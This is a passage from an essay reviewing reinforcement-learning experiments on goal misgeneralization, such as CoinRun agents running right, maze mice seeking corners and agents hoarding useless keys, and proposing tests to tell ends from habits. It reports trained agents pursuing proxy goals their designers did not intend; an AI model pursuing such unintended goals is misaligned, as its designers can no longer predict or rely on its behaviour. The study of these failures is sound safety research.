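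This is good evidence that the actor's behavior is better described as moving in a direction than as heading for a place. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from its value estimates would have concluded that it was heading for the wall and mispredicted what it did next.

One weakness of the test is that training episodes ended at the wall, so even an agent whose end was to reach the wall would have had no practice at staying there and might do anything after touching it. But we would expect such an agent to stop or turn back at least occasionally, and the trained agent never did.

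An agent could also have the end of getting as far right as possible, and would then treat the passable wall as a way to get further. A level in which the agent has to go left first to get further right would help settle this, but Langosco and colleagues report no such test. The simplest description of the CoinRun agent is that it has a strong tendency to move right, responds skillfully to obstacles, and is perhaps slightly attracted to nearby coins.

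### The cheese in the corner

The mouse is a harder case. The maze game normally puts the cheese in a random place, so Langosco and colleagues restored the usual game when they moved the cheese out of the corner for their test. The same program generated the walls of the training and test mazes.

The new walls in each maze rule out a memorized route, but not a learned response to the layout. The network had trained on many thousands of mazes in which the correct move always led toward the upper right corner. It could have learned which moves to make in response to which arrangements of walls without representing the corner as something to reach. A test maze differs from a training maze only in the position of the cheese, so these responses would lead the network to the corner there too.

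A tendency to move up and right would not be enough alone to reach the corner. The program builds the mazes with Kruskal's algorithm, which connects all the open squares without creating loops, so there is only one route between any two squares. That route sometimes leads away from the corner before leading back to it.

Langosco and colleagues do not report how often this happened, but a small case gives some idea. There are 192 ways to join a 3-by-3 grid of cells into a loop-free maze. In 22 of them, the route between opposite corners has to move away from the target at some point, so a mouse that could only move up and right would get stuck. Larger mazes have longer routes with more chances to double back, so the proportion of such mazes should be much higher at larger sizes.

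In 2021, jbkjr and Langosco described both the mouse and the CoinRun agent as having learned simple proxies in terms of their actions, such as moving as far right as possible. adamShimi objected in a comment that getting to the corner of a maze seems much more complex than always moving right. The 2022 paper is closer to his view, since it classifies the CoinRun actor's proxy as a direction and the mouse's as a location, a distinction that the detours justify.

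The mouse's detours are still not good evidence of an end, because it practiced them throughout training. A better test would use a kind of obstacle that the training mazes never contained, such as a door that closes after the mouse has set out, and check whether it finds another route. Loop-free mazes have only one route to the reward, so the experimenter would have to add a second.

### Cheese near the corner, and occasionally elsewhere

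Langosco and colleagues then made the corner a less reliable guide to the cheese. In a series of training runs, they put the cheese at random within a region in the upper right of the maze, increasing the region's size from 1 to 16 across the runs. They then tested all the agents with the cheese anywhere in the maze. Agents trained with larger regions did better, but agents still used location as a proxy until the region was quite large. A later study examined the internal workings of a network from this series in detail.

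Langosco and colleagues found this somewhat surprising. It shows, as the original maze experiment could not, that the mouse learned to respond to the cheese to some extent. If the region is five squares wide, the cheese can be in up to 25 squares, and a mouse that went to the corner and stayed there would usually miss it. A likely explanation is that the mouse learned to go to the upper right, and then to go to the cheese when it is near.

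The same kind of rule could explain the success of Shah and colleagues' agents in CoinRun. Running right takes the agent past most of the coins, so the rule works even for coin positions it never met in training. In a maze, going to the upper right doesn't take the mouse past cheese in the lower left, so the rule fails. One type of policy could therefore produce both results, even though only the CoinRun agents seem to have learned the right goal.

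In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built a similar maze game on a 15-by-15 grid and put the cheese in the top left corner in all but a small share of the training mazes. With standard training, the mouse continued to favor the corner until that share reached about 10 percent. In CoinRun, 2 percent had already made a large difference, so there doesn't seem to be a general threshold.

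They also prove that rare exceptions may have little effect. Suppose that the total reward in a maze ranges from 0 to 1, and that a share α of the training mazes separates the cheese from the corner. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 in each of those mazes and does as well as possible in the rest, so its average loss is at most α. If training gets only within ε of the best possible average, it can produce such a mouse whenever α ≤ ε. With exceptions in 1 percent of mazes, for example, ignoring the cheese lowers the average reward by at most 0.01. The proof shows that this outcome is possible, but whether it happens depends on the learning method's inductive biases, which the proof doesn't cover.

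Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested where in a maze the trained mice could reach the cheese. They kept the walls and the mouse's starting square the same and moved only the cheese, through 122 positions. They tested one training run in each setting. Mice trained with more exceptions reached the cheese in a larger share of the positions. The change was gradual, with some mice reaching the cheese in some positions and missing it in others.

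This pattern is hard to explain if training gave the mouse a single end, either "corner" or "cheese." A collection of responses that each cover part of the maze would produce it without further assumptions, and would fit Carlsmith's description of messy goal-directedness. A single end could also produce it if the mouse recognized cheese in some places and not in others.

The paper's main proposal is to train on the levels where the agent does worst relative to what was possible. The shortfall is the agent's *regret*,

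G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where V(π; θ) is the expected total reward of policy π in level θ and the maximum is over all policies π′. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret when the cheese is far from the corner, so a program that looks for high regret will find such mazes and use them more often. In this game, the methods of this type that they tested worked with exceptions in only 1 percent of the underlying mazes, and some worked with fewer.

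Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe the aim as getting the agent to internalize the correct goal. The improvement is real, but success is as hard to interpret as failure. A mouse that reaches the cheese in every familiar type of maze may have the cheese as its end, or it may have learned responses to the layout that now depend on where the cheese is.

### A policy simple enough to read

One has to infer a neural network's rule from its behavior or search for it in a very large number of weights. Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, instead trained a decision tree policy, which selects each action through a short series of yes-or-no questions. One of his tests was DistShift, a small gridworld in which the agent has to get past lava to a goal in the top right corner. During training, the goal and the lava were always in the same places.

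The tree solved this task consistently. Each of its questions was whether a certain object was in a certain square of the 3-by-3 area the agent could see, so Marton could read off the rule it had learned. The rule was essentially to keep an empty square on the agent's left, so that it followed the wall, and not to step into lava. This was enough to bring the agent to the goal, although the rule did not include looking for the goal or finding a way around lava.

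Marton concluded from the tree that the agent had not learned the task. He then moved the goal and the lava, and the agent got stuck. When he retrained it with varied positions, the new tree solved the varied levels, and he described it as identifying the goal and walking into it.

This is a clear case of a habit that looks like the pursuit of an outcome until something changes. "Trying to reach the goal" and "trying to reach the top right corner" are both poor descriptions of the agent's rule, though either would have seemed reasonable to someone who had only watched the agent in training.

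The comparison with the mouse has limits. The tree trained on a single arrangement, without the variety that Langosco and colleagues consider necessary for goal misgeneralization. Marton presents the result as goal misgeneralization, but by Shah and colleagues' definition it looks more like a capability failure, because the agent got stuck instead of competently pursuing another goal. His trees are also small, which favors short rules. The case shows that a habit can be enough for reliable success in training, but it doesn't show that larger networks learn similar habits.

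Wall-following can also do more than this example suggests. In a loop-free maze, an agent that always keeps a wall on the same side will eventually pass through every square, including the corner. It would go down many dead ends, so route length would distinguish it from a mouse that goes directly to the corner. Langosco and colleagues do not report route lengths for their mouse.

### Starting beyond the old target

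The experiments moved rewards, walls and lava, but their reports describe no test in which the agent started beyond the reward's old location.

| Test | What changed | What stayed fixed | Agent's start |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, coin moved (Langosco and colleagues; Shah and colleagues; Armstrong and colleagues) | Position of the coin | Way of generating levels | Left end |
| CoinRun, passable wall (Langosco and colleagues) | End wall no longer stops the agent | Trained network | Left end |
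| Maze, cheese moved (Langosco and colleagues) | Position of the cheese | Way of generating walls | No change reported |
| Maze, wider region (Langosco and colleagues) | Region for the cheese in training | Test with cheese anywhere | No change reported |
| Maze, 122 cheese positions (Abdel Sadek and colleagues) | Position of the cheese | Walls | Same square throughout |
| DistShift (Marton) | Positions of the goal and lava | Decision tree | No change reported |

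*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a post summarizing a summer school discussion, points out in a footnote that starting the agent away from the left edge could distinguish "always travel to the right" from "go to the end of the level". No result of such a test seems to have been published. Langosco and colleagues used random starts only in a gridworld where they scripted the paths to try out a formal score.

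The passable wall comes closest, since it lets the agent walk past its old target. For this network, that is almost as good as starting it there. It has no memory, so how it arrived can affect its actions beyond the wall only through what the frame shows. It kept moving right. Starting the character at rest well beyond the wall would still be worth trying, because it would remove any effect of momentum and show whether the agent ever turns back from further away.

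The mazes need a different change, because no square lies above the upper right corner or to the right of it. An experimenter could extend the maze upward and to the right, so that the old corner became an interior square, and start some mice beyond it. A mouse looking for the old location would go back down and to the left, while one looking for the corner of whatever maze it was in would head for the new corner. Either behavior in a maze with unfamiliar obstacles would be better evidence of an end than any number of further tests with the cheese moved.

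## Experiments that offer a choice between two objects

Experiments that move the reward test whether an agent pursues an object or a location. Another design removes location from the comparison by training an agent to reach an object, such as a yellow line, that is placed randomly in each maze. The test then offers two new objects, one with the old color and one with the old shape. In training, "go to the yellow thing" and "go to the line" earn exactly the same reward, so the agent's choice depends on which features it happened to learn.

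A choice between two objects can show which features attract an agent, but not whether the agent is pursuing an end or only approaching a cue, because either would lead it to one of the objects.

### A yellow gem or a red line

Langosco and colleagues ran this experiment in their maze game, training the agent to reach a yellow diagonal line instead of the cheese. In test mazes with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, the agent went to the gem 89 percent of the time (n = 102), not counting mazes where it had to pass through the line to get there. This is goal misgeneralization only if the designers wanted the agent to collect lines, since an agent meant to collect yellow things would have generalized correctly.

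*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) reports a weakness in this test, found while trying to reproduce it. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels, then shrinks the picture to 64 by 64 for the agent. In the largest mazes, this leaves each square two or three pixels wide, so an object can disappear. In a sample of 100 levels, the line was invisible about half the time and the gem about 20 percent of the time.

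A short calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose an agent has no preference. It goes to the visible object when it can see only one, and otherwise picks at random. It would choose the gem with probability

1/2 + (0.5 − 0.2)/2 = 0.65.

The difference in visibility could therefore account for some of the 89 percent, but probably not all of it.

The same problem would have affected training, where the agent often couldn't see the line it had to find. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that it may have learned both to go to a visible line and to follow a search rule, such as keeping to the left wall. In that case, part of its apparent pursuit of the line was a habit that didn't depend on the line.

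### Detection through one color channel

Ramanauskas and Şimşek then built a simpler game with 5-by-5 mazes, no dead ends, pure colors, and objects large enough for the agent to see their shapes. A training run took about 40 minutes of computing instead of 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000 agents and test them in over 10 million episodes. The first agent again preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

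They next trained 100 agents that differed only in the *random seed*, a number that determines the starting weights and the training levels. They tested each agent on 1,000 levels and recorded which object it reached first. An agent heading for one object stepped on an invisible one about 20 percent of the time, so they counted reaching an object first on 80 percent of levels as a full preference. Trained agents took about 4 steps to reach an object, while an agent moving at random took 96.

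Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. Neither "go to yellow" nor "go to lines" explains this, because an agent following the first rule should choose the gem both times and one following the second should choose the line.

The explanation seems to be in how the agent receives colors. Its picture consists of three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is full red plus full green, with no blue. On a black background, the objects look like this in each channel:

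| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | Line | Line | Nothing |
| Yellow gem | Gem | Gem | Nothing |
| Red line | Line | Nothing | Nothing |
| Green line | Nothing | Line | Nothing |

An agent that learned to find the yellow line through the green channel can't see the red line, so it goes to the gem. If the line is green instead, the agent sees both objects and can choose the line. An agent that uses the red channel can choose the red line but goes to the gem when the line is green. An agent that prefers the trained shape whenever it can see it can therefore appear to prefer color over shape, which would be another case of failed recognition.

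To check the channel explanation, the researchers trained 100 more agents on black backgrounds. These agents split roughly evenly between a red line and a green line, and many had no strong preference. If the explanation is right, agents that prefer the green line to the red line should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. They tended to, and the first preference accounted for 56 percent of the variation in the second (R² = 0.56).

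The remaining variation has no clear explanation. In another experiment, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where the line was visible only in the red channel. They then offered the agents a choice between a yellow line and a red gem. Both objects are visible in the red channel, and only the yellow line has the trained shape, yet the agents split about evenly. The researchers say they don't know why. Some agents may have avoided the yellow line because it also appears in the green channel, which had never contained a goal. Agents from this group seemed to avoid green and blue lines in other tests, perhaps because they mistook the lines for walls.

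"Responds to the green channel" still describes many of these agents better than "wants yellow things", because it correctly predicts that they will choose a green line over a yellow gem. But it only describes what the agent detects. An agent could have the end of reaching whatever appears in its green channel, and could find new routes to it when the old ones fail. The case study therefore corrects the description of the agent's supposed goal, but doesn't settle whether the agent has a goal.

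The differences between seeds also limit what one trained network can show. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, visible in all three channels. Only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Another did worse than random movement when both objects were lines visible in only one channel. Someone who had trained only one of these two agents could easily have mistaken its odd behavior for a general result of the training.

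### Scores for 24 objects

One choice between a gem and a line shows little about whether an agent's preferences are consistent with one another. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested consistency by offering each agent every possible pair from a set of 24 objects.

Their mazes are 8-by-8 grids in which each square has a 20 percent chance of being a wall. The program discards mazes with unreachable squares, then places the agent and one goal object at random. The agent receives +1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 for every other step, up to a limit of 200 steps. The goal is a cross, diamond, plus or ring in black, red or blue, which makes 12 possible goals.

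Brown and Young trained one agent on each of the 12 goals for 3 million steps. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on a different one of the eight red or black goals. This gave them 12 one-stage agents and 96 two-stage agents, or 108 in all. The test objects also included a new color, green, and two new shapes. The 24 objects form 276 pairs, and each agent played 100 episodes with each pair.

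They summarized the choices with Elo scores, which chess organizations use to rank players. Each object has a score V for a given agent, and the probability that the agent reaches A rather than B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)).

Suppose an agent's scores are 400 for a red cross, 200 for a red ring and 0 for a blue ring. It chooses the red cross over the red ring with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 0.76 (odds of about 3.2 to 1), and the red ring over the blue ring with the same probability. The scores of the red cross and the blue ring differ by 400, so under the formula the agent must choose the red cross over the blue ring with probability of about 0.91, or odds of 10 to 1. If an agent had the first two preferences but usually chose the blue ring over the red cross, its preferences would form a cycle, and no set of scores could describe them.

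Agents sometimes reach neither object before time runs out. Brown and Young treated this outcome as another competitor and set its score at zero, so a negative score means that the agent tends to leave the object alone. The average score was negative, so these agents did not pursue most objects they saw.

One test of whether the scores captured something stable was to fit them to three quarters of an agent's pairs and predict the rest. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent reached more often in 89.73 percent of the held-out pairs. This figure is an average over a larger set of 298 agents, including some that had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. It excludes pairs where the two objects' shares of the choices differed by less than 10 percentage points. The predicted probabilities were off by about 9 percentage points on average.

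Training did not require this consistency, since the 108 main agents had never seen two objects in the same maze. The result counts against the idea that agents behave erratically when they face an unfamiliar choice. It also shows that an agent's choice in one pair usually helps predict its choices in others.

### Why color wins in some studies and shape in others

In these mazes, shape generally influenced the agents more than color did, whereas the agent of Langosco and colleagues seemed to choose by color. Brown and Young attribute their result to a bias toward shape in convolutional networks, the type of image-processing network used in all these maze experiments, and cite two earlier papers for this bias. In one, *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), a network trained on a large collection of photographs matched objects by shape rather than color 68 percent of the time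 on one set of images and 97 percent on another.

The wider evidence doesn't support a general preference for shape. The other paper they cite, *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018), notes that a network can identify a color from a single pixel, which is much simpler than identifying a shape. In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), Hermann and Lampinen trained networks on images in which color and shape predicted the label equally well, and the networks favored color. Color was also easier to extract from the untrained networks. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021), Scimeca, Oh and colleagues found a strong preference for color in three kinds of network that classified simple figures on black backgrounds.

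Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested networks on photographic negatives, which keep an object's shape but change its colors. Networks that performed equally well on ordinary images differed greatly in how well they performed on the negatives. Hosseini and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks have no intrinsic shape bias.

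A better explanation is that a network's choice depends partly on how easy each feature is to extract from the pictures. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) call this ease *availability* in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. In one of their experiments, a network relied on the color of a large object even though the color of a smaller one predicted the label better.

Shape is much easier to make out in one maze game than in the other. In Langosco and colleagues' game, a visible object could be as small as one to four pixels, and a diagonal line of two pixels has hardly any shape. Brown and Young draw each square at 16 by 16 pixels and give the agent the full image. The textured backgrounds in Langosco and colleagues' game may also have made shape less useful. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) reports that networks' measured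 shape bias rose as the background texture became less prominent.

The color of the floor could matter too. On a black floor, a pure red object and a pure blue one share no color channel, so a network that learned to detect a red cross through the red channel can't detect a blue cross. On a white floor, both crosses show up as dark shapes in the green channel, so what the network learned about one can carry over to the other. Brown and Young use black for walls and for some goals, so their floor must be lighter than black. This may be one reason shape transferred so well between colors in their game. Training the same network on both floors would be a simple way to check.

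Even within one game, whether an agent prefers shape or color depends on the particular shape. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. The overall preference for shape over color is therefore an average over a small set of shapes and colors, and another set could reverse it.

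### Values that survive a second stage of training

Brown and Young define an agent's "values" as its average scores for all objects with a given feature. They found that values from the first stage of training persisted through the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, compared with an agent trained only on the red cross. Across all the two-stage agents, a feature that had appeared only in the first goal scored much higher than it did in matched agents that had never trained on it.

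The result was different when the two goals shared a feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross came to value red more strongly, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did.

They explain both results with a model they call *latent policy gradients*. It represents an agent by ten numbers, called latent variables, instead of the network's 4.8 million weights. Let w be the list of these numbers and φ a list of ones and zeros that marks an object's features. The value of the object is

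v = φ · Sw,

where the matrix S controls how quickly the agent learns each feature and how much training on one feature affects others. The model simulates each stage of training by adjusting w to make the agent more likely to choose the goal. If a stage runs to completion, the change in w is approximately

Δw = [(1/τ − v_g) / ‖Sᵀφ_g‖²] Sᵀφ_g.

Here g is the goal, v_g is its value at the start of the stage and τ is a fitted constant. The adjustment stops when the goal's value reaches 1/τ.

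In the simplest case, S has no effect, all values start at zero and an object's value is the sum of a weight for its color and a weight for its shape. If 1/τ is 2, the formula gives these weights:

| Training | Blue | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

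In the second row, training on the red cross doesn't change the weights for blue and diamond, so both persist. In the third row, the red cross already has a value of 1 when the second stage starts, because the agent values red. Training only has to add 1 more, split equally between red and cross. Red ends up stronger than after training on the red cross alone, and cross ends up weaker, as in the experiments.

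Brown and Young measured how far the model's predictions were from the observed choices, with zero as a perfect score. The full model scored 0.151, compared with 0.368 for treating all outcomes as equally likely. A version that used only the last stage of training scored 0.204, so the first stage matters. A version that used both stages but ignored their order scored 0.153, almost as well as the full model. Order affects some agents but explains little of the overall variation. The model also predicted two-stage agents reasonably well after they fitted it only to one-stage agents.

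In the main experiments, the second-stage mazes contained only the new goal, so an agent still drawn to blue diamonds lost no reward, and training put little pressure on it to remove the attraction. A habit could survive for the same reason. The attraction's persistence matters for safety because it shows that later training may leave earlier tendencies in place, but it doesn't show that the agent acted to preserve them or cared about what would happen in later episodes.

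Brown and Young also trained each agent with only one random seed, and the color-channel experiments show how much the choice of seed can matter. They argue that the many similar combinations of goals partly make up for this, which is reasonable for the averages but not for an individual agent such as the one trained on the blue diamond and the red cross. They used only one network architecture, one training algorithm and one kind of maze.

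### Coherent choices without an end

It is tempting to infer from coherent preferences that an agent has ends and ranks them. But cue approach can produce the same coherence. Suppose each visible object attracts an agent with a strength

u = (weight of its color) + (weight of its shape),

and the agent goes to A rather than B with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(u_A − u_B))). If we multiply every strength by 400/ln 10, or about 174, we get the Elo formula exactly. This agent's preferences are therefore coherent by construction, although it responds only to how objects look and has no representation of what reaching them would bring about.

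Brown and Young's model has this form, and it fits their data well. They fitted each agent's choices in two ways, with a separate value for each of the 24 objects and with only ten feature weights. Both fits improve on treating all outcomes as equally likely, and the ten weights achieve about 88 percent of the improvement that the 24 values do. Brown and Young also note that their model strongly resembles the Rescorla-Wagner model of Pavlovian conditioning, which describes how animals come to associate cues with rewards or punishments. Given that resemblance, the scores provide no particular reason to prefer an explanation in terms of ends. They don't rule one out either, since the values of things an agent really pursues could also be sums of their features.

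Visual attraction alone wouldn't get the agents around walls, but like the mouse, they had practiced finding routes throughout training. An agent that combined this skill with an attraction to certain features would seem to behave just as these agents did.

A stable preference can also be left over from a trained sequence. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis from the University of Cape Town, describes an agent trained in a game called Heist to collect a blue key, a green key and a red key, in that order, to open the locks between it and a gem. The researchers then put the keys and the gem in the four arms of a maze without locks, so the agent could go straight to the gem. The agent took the blue key first 93 percent of the time. A scoring system would rank the blue key highest, even though in training it had been only the first step toward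 the gem.

To tell whether an agent is pursuing an end or only approaching a cue, an experimenter needs to keep the objects' appearance the same and change what the agent can achieve by reaching them. Suppose an agent strongly prefers red crosses and usually ignores blue rings. The experimenter puts a red cross behind a closed door that opens when the agent touches a blue ring. An agent whose end is to reach the cross should now go to the ring first. If fixed weights on the objects' features determine its choices, the agent should be no more drawn to the ring than before.

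The agent would first have to learn how such doors work, in separate training with other objects. The picture would have to show whether the door is open, because the network has no memory. Since this training could create a habit of opening doors, the experimenter should also test the agent with something it normally ignores behind the door. If the agent touched the ring when the door blocked the way to a red cross, but not when there was only another blue ring behind it, that would be good evidence of an end.

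## Experiments in which the pursued object is no longer useful

In the key-and-chest game that Ngo and colleagues cite, keys are useful only for opening chests. Langosco and colleagues used this game to test whether an agent would still collect keys when there was nothing for them to open. Shah and colleagues ran two similar experiments, one with shields that no longer protected against anything and one with a partner that led the agent to the wrong places. In all three experiments, the agent largely kept doing what had helped it in training.

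### Surplus keys

The game, Keys and Chests, takes place in a maze. When the agent touches a key, the key moves to an inventory shown in the top right corner of the picture. If the agent has a key when it reaches a chest, the chest opens and uses up one key. Only opening a chest earns reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so the agent could use every key it found. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half of the keys had no use.

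The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Langosco and colleagues describe its objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that it may have learned this because it found keys more often than it opened chests. That can only be part of the explanation, because a competent agent in the training mazes uses each key on one chest, so it picks up keys and opens chests equally often. The agent would find keys more often mainly early in training, when it still bumps into keys without reaching a chest.

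Collecting surplus keys is only weak evidence that the agent's end was not to open chests, because the extra trips cost little. With the discount factor of 0.999 used in these experiments, opening a chest 50 steps later lowers its discounted value by

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05,

or about 5 percent. An agent that pursued chests a little wastefully could look much the same. Leaving a chest closed is stronger evidence, and the agent occasionally did this too. The keys in its own inventory distracted it, and it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect them.

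Those icons only show the keys the agent already has. If its end were to have keys, and it understood the display, it would have no reason to go to that corner. The behavior suggests that the look of a key attracts the agent, which would be cue approach. But an agent whose end is to collect keys could also go there if it mistook the icons for keys in the maze. This agent has no memory, so it can't discover that its attempts keep failing.

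The icons must normally attract the agent less than a chest does, because during training it saw an icon whenever it held a key and still opened chests. But in the test mazes, icons accumulate while chests run out. Suppose each icon attracts the agent with a strength of 1 and a chest with a strength of 5. An agent with two keys would go to the chest, and one with six would go to the icons. A policy that adds up attractions like this would get stuck only sometimes, as the trained agent did.

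The agent also earned much less reward in the test mazes than in the training mazes. This drop is hard to interpret, because the number of chests an agent can open is limited by the number of keys or chests, whichever is smaller, and Langosco and colleagues don't report how many of each there were.

### Shields without monsters

Shah and colleagues built Monster Gridworld, a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. An apple earns +1, and a collision with a monster earns −1 unless the agent is carrying a shield, in which case the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. The best policy is to concentrate on shields while monsters remain, and then on apples.

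Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all on episodes of 200 steps. For each training length they trained ten agents, dropped the best and the worst, and ran the other eight for 100 episodes each. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so the agents trained on 25 steps had hardly any experience of a grid without monsters. In the test, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting many shields. They collected more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on 200 steps. Shah and colleagues place these agents in the middle of a spectrum between always preferring shields and preferring shields only when there are monsters.

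Agents trained on 100 steps behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200. Once the monsters were gone, they picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random.

This experiment is closer to a devaluation test than the key game is, because the agent can see everything that makes a shield worthless. However, the 100-step agents had practiced in grids without monsters and could have learned to go for apples there without representing what shields are for, so their success is weak evidence about ends. The 25-step agents had little chance to learn that destroyed monsters stay away, so even an agent that collected shields for protection might have kept a few in reserve. The most informative result would have been a 25-step agent that lost interest in shields as soon as the monsters were gone, because it would have had to combine what it knew about shields with what it saw, without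 having practiced the right response.

### A partner that leads the wrong way

The agent with the misleading partner could observe its own failures because it received its past reward as an input. It came from earlier research on learning by imitation, and its task was to visit colored spheres in an order that changed between episodes. It got a positive reward for visiting the correct next sphere and a negative reward for visiting a wrong one. In training, a partner bot often visited the spheres in the right order and dropped out partway through. The agent learned to follow the partner and remember the order, so it must have had memory within an episode.

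Shah and colleagues then paired the agent with an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere next. In 100 test runs with five spheres each, the agent generally followed the anti-expert and accumulated more and more negative reward. Its average was far below the 0 or 1 that doing nothing or acting at random would usually earn, although with a reliable partner it did about as well as the partner.

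Shah and colleagues remark that this agent should, in principle, easily realize that it was visiting the wrong spheres. It had the information to do so, but a network uses an input only in the ways it learned during training. The training partners were always right, so the agent never had a chance to learn that a penalty can mean "stop following." The agent was also trained on a separate task of predicting the partner's position, which probably made that position easy for the network to use. But the partner was not always present, so the agent may have learned to use penalties when exploring alone. If so, its tendency to follow was strong enough to override them.

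In a similar case from 2022, now mainly of historical interest, Gopher responded to "6 + 2" by asking "What's 6?" and gave the right answer only after the user replied that 6 was 6. The prompt had instructed it to give the answer once it knew the values of all the variables, and "6 + 2" has none. Gopher wasn't repeating a fixed script of two questions, because it correctly handled expressions with one unknown and with three.

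### A habit by one standard, a wrong goal by another

Langosco and colleagues observe that the agent keeps pursuing useless keys and conclude that it has learned the wrong goal. A psychologist who works with rats would probably attribute the same behavior to habit. *Predictive representations* (2024) notes that in devaluation tests, researchers take continued work for a worthless outcome as a sign of habit.

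One can defend their reading by arguing that keys have become the agent's end. Let k be the number of keys the agent holds and c the number of closed chests. If it values only the chests it can open, one more key adds

min(k + 1, c) − min(k, c),

which is 1 while k is less than c and 0 after that. If it values the keys themselves, one more key always adds (k + 1) − k = 1. Surplus keys are worthless by the first standard and as good as any others by the second, so the test mazes have not devalued them for an agent of the second kind.

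This reply is correct but incomplete. The surplus keys count against the hypothesis that the agent collects keys in order to open chests, provided it can tell when it has enough. But they don't show whether collecting keys is a habit or an end. Psychologists can usually avoid this problem because a hungry rat values food before any training starts, so they have a good idea of what it is working for. Researchers can't do the same with a network, because it values nothing before training and what it values afterward is in dispute.

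The reply also needs further support, because one could say of any habit that performing it has become an end, and then no devaluation experiment could provide evidence against ends. Someone who holds that keys are the agent's end should therefore be able to say what would make a key worthless to the agent, and predict that the agent would then stop pursuing it.

### How to devalue a key

An improved version of the game could have red keys that open only red chests and blue keys that open only blue ones. Every key would have a chest of its color in training, but the experimenter would leave out the red chests in the test. An agent that collects keys only to open chests should ignore the red keys and still collect the blue ones. It wouldn't need to count anything. Whether it still collected blue keys would also show whether the unfamiliar maze had simply disrupted its behavior. Adams and Dickinson's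 second food served a similar purpose.

If the agent still collects the red keys, the next step is to devalue the keys. Some keys could have a visible crack and disappear on contact without entering the inventory. An agent whose end is to have keys should ignore the cracked ones, while an agent attracted by the look of a key should still go to them.

| Hypothesis | Red keys without red chests | Cracked keys |
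|---|---|---|
| Keys are a means to chests | Ignores them | Ignores them |
| Having keys is the end | Collects them | Ignores them |
| The look of a key attracts the agent | Collects them | Goes to them |

The agent has to learn what a crack means, but it must not practice avoiding cracked keys, since that could create a new habit. The game could move the agent onto cracked keys while the network learns only to predict the next picture. Adams and Dickinson's rats learned in roughly the same way, since they were away from the lever when they learned that the pellets were bad. A copy of the network could go through the same training with cracks that have no effect, to check that the extra training hadn't changed its behavior in some other way.

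An agent that still goes to cracked keys may not have learned that they are useless. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) describes a human parallel. Patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder kept responding for outcomes that experimenters had told them were worthless, but they also knew less than healthy participants about which response earned which outcome. An experimenter could check whether the key collector's network correctly predicts that touching a cracked key will leave the inventory unchanged. If it does and the agent still goes to the key, that is good evidence that having keys is not the agent's end.

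Schulz and Scheuber have proposed, but not run, a devaluation test for AI agents in general. They would train one copy of an agent briefly and an identical copy at length, then devalue the outcome by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent about the change. They would then test both copies without feedback. They warn that behavior alone does little to narrow down the explanation, because an agent can solve such simple tasks in many ways. They would therefore also silence the pathway inside the agent that links the cue to the response, and see whether the agent becomes sensitive to the outcome's value. Silencing the pathway is only possible if an experimenter can distinguish it from the rest of the network.

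### What a fixed policy can register

The cracks have to be visible because the key collector has no memory and its weights are fixed during a test. If an experimenter secretly stopped rewarding opened chests, the agent would behave as before whether it had an end or a habit. A change in value can affect an agent only if the change is visible in the picture, the agent has memory, or its weights change.

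When the weights change, the agent may learn directly that its action is no longer rewarded, a problem Adams and Dickinson avoided by withholding the pellets. This kind of learning occurred in Tree Gridworld, another of Shah and colleagues' environments, where the agent earned +1 for every tree it chopped and kept learning without any resets. Trees grew back more slowly when fewer were left, and the agent usually cut down all of them. After a long period of almost no reward, it learned to leave the last few trees standing. It stopped a behavior that had become harmful only after experiencing the harm many times, and a habit can weaken in the same way.

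Memory is more promising. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) describes recurrent networks that receive their last action and reward as inputs. Training on a series of related tasks turned the networks' internal activity into a second learning procedure, separate from the one that had adjusted their weights. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes a later model of this type that learns a new task quickly while its weights stay fixed. *Doing the right thing for the right reason* (2023) points out that without such adaptation, an agent would blindly follow its trained policy even if circumstances changed.

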